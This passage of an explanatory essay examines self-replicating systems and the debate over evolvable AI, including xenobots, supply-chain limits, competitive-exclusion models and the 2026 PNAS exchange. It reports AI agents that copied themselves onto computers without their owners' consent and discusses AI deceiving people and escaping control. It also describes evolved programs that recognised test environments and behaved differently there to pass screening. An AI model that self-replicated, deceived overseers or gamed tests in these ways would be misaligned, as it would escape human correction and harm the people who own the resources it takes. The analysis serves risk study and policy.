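The experiment does not show evolution, because the offspring form from loose cells already in the dish and do not inherit their parents' DNA. Kriegman and colleagues emphasise that the ability to replicate did not have to be specifically evolved or genetically engineered. Some developmental biologists object to calling the clumps robots. In *Biological Robots*, Douglas Blackiston, who built the xenobots, reports the criticism that they are just a well-known kind of embryonic frog tissue. He thinks the criticism has merit but is too narrow a view of the work.

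Xenobots pose little danger of a population boom because they can reproduce only by using loose cells. If their number doubled every five days, twenty doublings from a single xenobot would take 100 days and require about three billion cells, which someone would have to separate from frog embryos.

### Why building bodies is slower than copying files

| Replicator | What it needs for one copy | Where this comes from | Time per copy |
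|---|---|---|---|
| Language model installed by an AI agent | A computer with a suitable processor | The computer's owner, without consent | 30–60 minutes |
| Five-module seal | Five finished modules and an operator | The research team | Not given |
| Xenobot | About 3,000 loose frog cells | The research team | About 5 days |
| Freitas's nanoscale replicator | About 70 million atoms and a source of energy | Living things | About 100 seconds (calculated) |

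Copying a program is fast because other people have already built the machinery it requires. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a file requires an operating system, just as copying a page requires a photocopier. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carried its own equipment for construction and for copying its blueprint, and took only simple parts from its surroundings. No robot comes close to this. A robot that had to make its own computer chips would need a chip factory and the mines and power plants that supply it.

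If robots depend on parts from human factories, they can't multiply faster than the factories produce those parts. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 modules a day, enough for 200 seals. A population of 200 seals could double in a day, but a population of 20,000 would need 100 days. To keep growing exponentially, the robots would have to expand every stage of the supply chain at the same rate, and the slowest stage would limit the rest, as sulphur does in Freitas's calculation.

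Wear slows growth further. Freitas and Merkle note that real machines would eventually break down or switch to other work, rather than reproduce forever as in simple growth formulas. If robots complete fewer than one copy each, on average, before breaking down, they cannot maintain their population, however many parts are available.

Software depends on the same factories, but it can start with all the computers that already exist. These computers are a stock, like the old lichen on St Matthew Island, except that running a program does not use them up. A population of programs can double quickly until it has taken the machines it can reach, and then it has to wait for new ones. For Freitas's replicators the stock would be the biosphere, which is why his calculation produces such a fast boom.

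Engineered bacteria are a more realistic case of fast physical growth. The 2011 paper on evolving things suggests designing bacteria to clean up oil spills and notes that bacteria, unlike robots, can already reproduce. They would need no factories or finished parts. Their growth would still be limited. Freitas points out that even the fastest bacteria can digest only certain kinds of matter and need the right temperature and acidity.

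## Whether evolving AI would compete with humans

Van Hateren expected evolving agents to compete with humans. In 2026 a similar prediction led to a dispute in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. It began in April with *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they warn that it may soon emerge.

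### Breeding and open evolution

Müller and his co-authors distinguish between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people choose which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, the systems that leave the most copies become common without anyone choosing them. Tierra was an ecosystem in this sense, although Ray kept it inside a virtual computer.

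Humans may not be able to keep the breeding of AI under control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. According to the statement, animal breeders select for traits that do not affect their control over the animals' reproduction, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape control.

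According to the statement, a replicator does not need intelligence to do harm, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates mammals. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it can inherit what its predecessors learned and improve itself by design. Since AI and humans share resources, the institute expects that an efficient replicator will "sooner or later" divert some that humans need to survive.

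### Why imperfect limits select for escape

Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for replicators that evade it. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria, because the resistant ones survive and multiply.

A defence can seem to work while resistant replicators are multiplying. Suppose a million replicators double in each round, and defenders then remove 60 per cent of them, so the population shrinks by a fifth per round. One replicator has a trait, inherited by its descendants, that lets defenders remove only 10 per cent of its line each round. After 16 rounds the total has fallen by 96 per cent, to about 40,000, and the defence seems to be working. By round 24 there are more than a million again, nearly all of them resistant.

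Rainey (2023) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop programs from evolving to replicate faster in Avida, a system inspired by Tierra. He moved each mutant to a separate test environment, measured its growth and eliminated it if it grew faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that recognised the test environment and paused their growth there, so they passed the test, returned to the main population and took it over. Ofria then varied the test environment at random to make it harder to recognise, but mutants evolved that hedged their bets.

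Eiben's plan to build every robot in a central facility might face the same problem, because selection could favour designs that behave well only during the tests before release. A limit that depends on a physical input, such as computer chips, is much harder to evade, because no small mutation would let a robot make its own chips. Exact copying would also prevent this kind of evolution, but it would not help if the original replicator could already evade the defence.

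### Boudry's objection

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that imperfect control would select for AI that resists it, but he doubts that AI is close to evolving outside human control. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* builds on a distinction between domesticated and feral AI that he and Simon Friederich drew in *The Selfish Machine*. He argues that today's AI is domesticated because people decide which systems to keep and copy, and they mostly want obedient and helpful ones. He also made his case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a short commentary in *PNAS*.

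One disagreement is about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues say that techniques like this are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because an agent's chance to reproduce depends on its scores on coding tests that people chose. He is right that people set the standard, but Ofria's mutants show that setting a standard does not guarantee the intended result.

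Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about publicly released models, which anyone can copy and modify. They think that so many people selecting for different things is more like an ecosystem than like selective breeding. Boudry compares it to the breeding of dogs and crops, which thousands of people shaped without a central plan. He accepts that criminals might breed harmful AI, but says the harm would come from their intentions and not from blind evolution.

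This counters the claim that having many users is the same as natural selection. It is less reassuring about population booms. A single breeder can stop breeding agents, but if thousands of people have copies of a replicator, any one of them can start a population.

Boudry also denies that greater intelligence brings a desire for dominance. Chess programs far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than weaker ones. He thinks such a desire would have to be programmed in or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true of a general drive to dominate, but simpler forms of exploitation can evolve much faster. In Tierra, parasites typically appeared after a few million executed instructions, or only about ten to fifteen generations.

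Boudry expects feral AI to be a lasting nuisance rather than a threat to human survival. He thinks it is likely to appear at some point, by accident or through malice, and would be very hard to eradicate. But he expects defenders to adapt, as they have to computer viruses, with the help of domesticated AI. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct.

### What the reply settles

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) first appeal to the precautionary principle. They quote the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, governments should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

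Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power that prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. The precautionary principle also doesn't answer his original objection, which was about how close the danger is, because it is a reason to act without knowing that. That reason is strong for a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, which would have few downsides and which Boudry supports anyway. It is weaker for placing all reproduction of AI systems under central human control, as Müller and colleagues want, because people copy and modify models every day for harmless purposes.

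When discussing how close the danger is, Müller and his co-authors cite models that have copied themselves, including those in Palisade's tests. They call these copies "unauthorized", but Palisade's researchers had told the agents to break in and install a model. The tests show that agents can reproduce, which evolution requires, but they don't show inherited differences that affect how many copies each lineage leaves. Müller and his colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability, and say that it makes a later transition to open evolution possible. Boudry's claim that AI has been domesticated so far therefore stands, but it gives little assurance about the future, since he expects some AI to escape eventually.

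The reply is stronger on testing. Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which Müller and colleagues call "phenotypic" evaluation, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If 10,000 tests reveal no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million copies each facing one such situation would produce about 300 failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged only by behaviour and appearance. But dogs could not recognise that they were being tested, and breeders could not make a million copies of a dog overnight.

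They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI would gain leverage over people and could use it to obtain the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, because the success of the deception doesn't affect their future copies. He adds that developers retrain models that behave this way, but concedes that apparent deception can still mislead people. But if some deceptive tendencies escape notice and carry over to later models, retraining could favour those that are hardest to detect.

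The reply does not address Boudry's argument about many breeders or his claim that an arms race would stop short of catastrophe. But his comparison with parasites has a weakness, because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, while a competitor can survive the loss of its rival and may even benefit from it. Boudry himself mentions one such case, in which humans drove large animals extinct in the late Pleistocene.

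### Thresholds for evolvable AI

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also in *PNAS*, say that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose checking every AI system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Something persists from one instance to the next, such as prompts, memories, tools or code.
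- It has ways to vary what persists, for example by rewriting or merging it.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to an environment where it can act, such as a web browser or cloud computers.

They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, which show what each version inherited and from where. Agents could not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would have to test in advance that they could shut it down.

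This would make a dangerous combination easier to notice, since ordinary safety tests usually examine one model, not a population. But the proposed thresholds mix prohibitions with technical requirements and include no numbers. Regulators could add a numerical threshold by requiring a system's fitness to stay below the replacement level. Lineage records would also be least useful after an escape, because nobody would be keeping them then.

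### Competitive exclusion

Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when one species drives out another that depends on the same limited resource. The standard model, the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, extends the logistic equation to two populations:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂]

Let N₁ be a resident population and N₂ a population of newcomers. K₁ and K₂ are the sizes each could reach alone. α measures how much one newcomer crowds the residents compared with one more resident, and β measures how much one resident crowds the newcomers compared with one more newcomer.

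Suppose both populations need the same resource, so that α = β = 1. The residents stop growing when the combined population reaches 800, but the newcomers need less of the resource per head and keep growing until it reaches 1,000. Between 800 and 1,000, the newcomers increase while the residents decline. If r is 1 per year for both and a single newcomer arrives among 800 residents, the two populations are equal after about 33 years, and only one resident is left after about 61 years.

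The result changes if the populations have partly different needs. With α = β = 0.5, they settle at 400 residents and 800 newcomers, so the residents survive at half their previous number.

A higher r would not have saved the residents in the first example. In these equations, r affects how quickly the winner takes over, but it affects who wins only when each population harms its rival more than itself, because the population that becomes numerous first can then exclude the other. Breeding faster also helps if it lets a population replace its losses when resources are scarce, which would appear in the model as a larger K.

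Replicators could outcompete humans only if both depended on the same limiting resource and nobody could stop the replicators. The replicators would also have to keep multiplying when too little of the resource was left for humans, or claim it before humans could.

Evolving AI and humans may not need many of the same resources. *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?* suggests that artificial organisms very different from natural ones would seldom compete with them for the same niche. Similarly, Sherwin (2024) says in *Pan-Evo* that AI does best in very different environments from humans, and expects that harm might be minimal if both behave intelligently. Software doesn't need food or drinking water, but its power stations and data centres may need the same land and water as humans, so the competition could be indirect.

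### Electricity, chips, land and money

TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists energy, computing power and data among the resources that AI shares with humans. Competition for data is unlikely to drive humans out, because copying data leaves the original in place. The risk is greater with electricity and chips, because a unit that one customer uses is not available to another.

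Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity, and only part of that went to AI. But demand is concentrated in certain regions. On the PJM grid, which serves 13 US states and Washington DC, the price of guaranteed generating capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26 and $329 for 2026–27. The grid's independent market monitor named the growth of data centres as the main reason for these higher prices, which other customers also pay.

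AI also competes with other users for memory chips. In December 2025 the manufacturer Micron announced that it would close its consumer memory business, Crucial, to improve supply to larger customers in faster-growing markets. It cited demand from AI data centres.

Today this demand comes from the owners and buyers of AI, not from self-reproducing agents. Companies build data centres because customers pay for AI or investors expect them to, and they would stop building if the money stopped. The prices show that AI and other users need the same resources, but not that AI is taking resources from humans to reproduce.

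Self-reproducing AI agents would need land mostly to generate electricity. The world has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. If solar panels produced an average of 50 kilowatts per hectare, that area could power about fourteen 700-watt data-centre processors, so agents that needed one processor each would use much less land per individual than humans. They would not have to take farmland, though, because solar panels also work in deserts.

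Replicators could use money to compete with humans without breaking into computers. An agent that earned more than its running costs could rent computers for its copies and outbid human customers. People currently own nearly everything it would want to buy and could refuse to sell, but a single owner gains little from refusing if others sell.

### Markets as a source of selection

Three years before the *PNAS* exchange, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armed forces could select for harmful AI even if the AI never copied itself. He compares an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to achieve more. Organisations adopt it, and their rivals copy them or fall behind. Agents that deceive and seek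 power spread in this way even though people make the choice at every step.

Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely in response to this argument. They argue that buyers with foresight can select for obedience and that market competition does not have to favour selfishness. Much depends on whether buyers can tell a harmful agent from a safe one.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines this question with an economic model in which machines use electricity to make either consumer goods or more machines. Firms decide how much electricity a machine gets, but its software determines how many machines it makes before it switches to consumer goods. Every new machine carries a copy of that software.

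Suppose a machine produces two units in its lifetime. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and one unit for consumers. A copying error creates a variant that makes 1.01 machines and 0.99 units for consumers. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, but if the variant always receives as much electricity as the others, its numbers grow by 1 per cent per generation and increase a millionfold in about 1,390 generations. Variants that make still more machines can then replace it.

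Ely and Szentes work out which outcomes are stable, meaning that a small number of variants can't take over.

| What buyers know about a machine | Possible outcomes | Which can be stable |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what its software does | Efficient production | Efficient production |
| Nothing | Efficient production, or machines that make only machines | Only machines making machines |
| A noisy signal of how many machines its producer made | Efficient production, or machines that make only machines | Only machines making machines |

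With full transparency, the market can set the price of the variant at zero. Its copies then earn nothing, so firms have no reason to supply the electricity it needs to multiply. If all machines look alike, they sell at the same price and receive the same electricity, so the variant spreads. In the end, machines use all the electricity to make more machines, and consumers get nothing.

More surprisingly, a noisy signal is not enough to stop the variant from spreading, however small the noise. Suppose the count of a machine's offspring can be wrong by at most 0.1. An efficient machine then never appears to make more than 1.1, and buyers destroy the offspring of any machine that appears to exceed that limit. The variant, which makes 1.01, appears to exceed it only if the count is more than 0.09 too high. If errors become steadily rarer towards the maximum, as in a triangular distribution, this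 happens in 0.5 per cent of cases. The variant's growth factor is then 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it still spreads. Halving the excess halves the variant's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so very small deviations succeed.

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the variant 5 per cent of the time. Its growth factor would be 0.96, so it would die out. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous distribution, in which the largest errors are vanishingly rare. Their claim that even the slightest lack of transparency is catastrophic is therefore too general.

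Humans in the model also have few defences. They can't change a machine's software or reinstall it from a trusted original, although real companies do this routinely. Reinstalling would prevent machines from inheriting copying errors. The electricity supply is fixed, so it keeps flowing even when consumers get nothing in return, whereas real owners could switch it off.

Still, the model shows how replicators could displace human consumption without escaping or breaking any law. Firms would keep buying and powering machines because each firm would have a reason to. The main protection would be the ability to see what a machine's software does, or at least to replace the software.

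### Dependence and mutual benefit

AI depends on people to build its chips and keep the power on, which might favour cooperation over competition. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, studies how separate organisms merge into one, as happened with mitochondria, which supply energy in our cells. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that came to reproduce only together with their host cells, so anything that harmed the cell harmed them too.

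In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) reports an experiment that shows why joint reproduction matters. His team grew 60 small communities of bacteria, each a mixture of a red and a green strain. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 communities and used two samples from each to start new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived, because selection on whole communities outweighed the green strain's advantage within them.

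Rainey thinks something similar could happen to humans and personal AI devices. If parents had to copy the contents of their devices to their children's devices, each person and their AI would pass to the next generation together. Algorithms that helped their users have surviving children would become more common. He notes that AI depends fully on humans from the start, while human dependence on AI would grow later. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) also argues that growing interdependence could lead selection to act on humans and AI as a unit.

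A partnership between humans and AI would not necessarily be good for the people involved. Mitochondria keep some DNA of their own but serve the cell, and Rainey worries that humans could become the subordinate partner in the same way. Political or religious groups could also demand that their followers use only AI trained to support their goals.

The arrangement would also fail if AI could spread by other routes. Rainey makes this point about the microbes in our bodies, which would evolve as one unit with us only if they passed strictly from mother to child. Software can move between devices in seconds, whereas a human generation takes decades. An AI that copied itself to strangers' devices could leave millions of copies before its user had a child, even if it harmed that user.

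Dependence on humanity as a whole is a weaker restraint, because selection could still favor overuse, as described in the reindeer section. Replicators that ruined the chip factories would eventually be harmed, but until then the lineages that diverted the most electricity from the factories could make the most copies.
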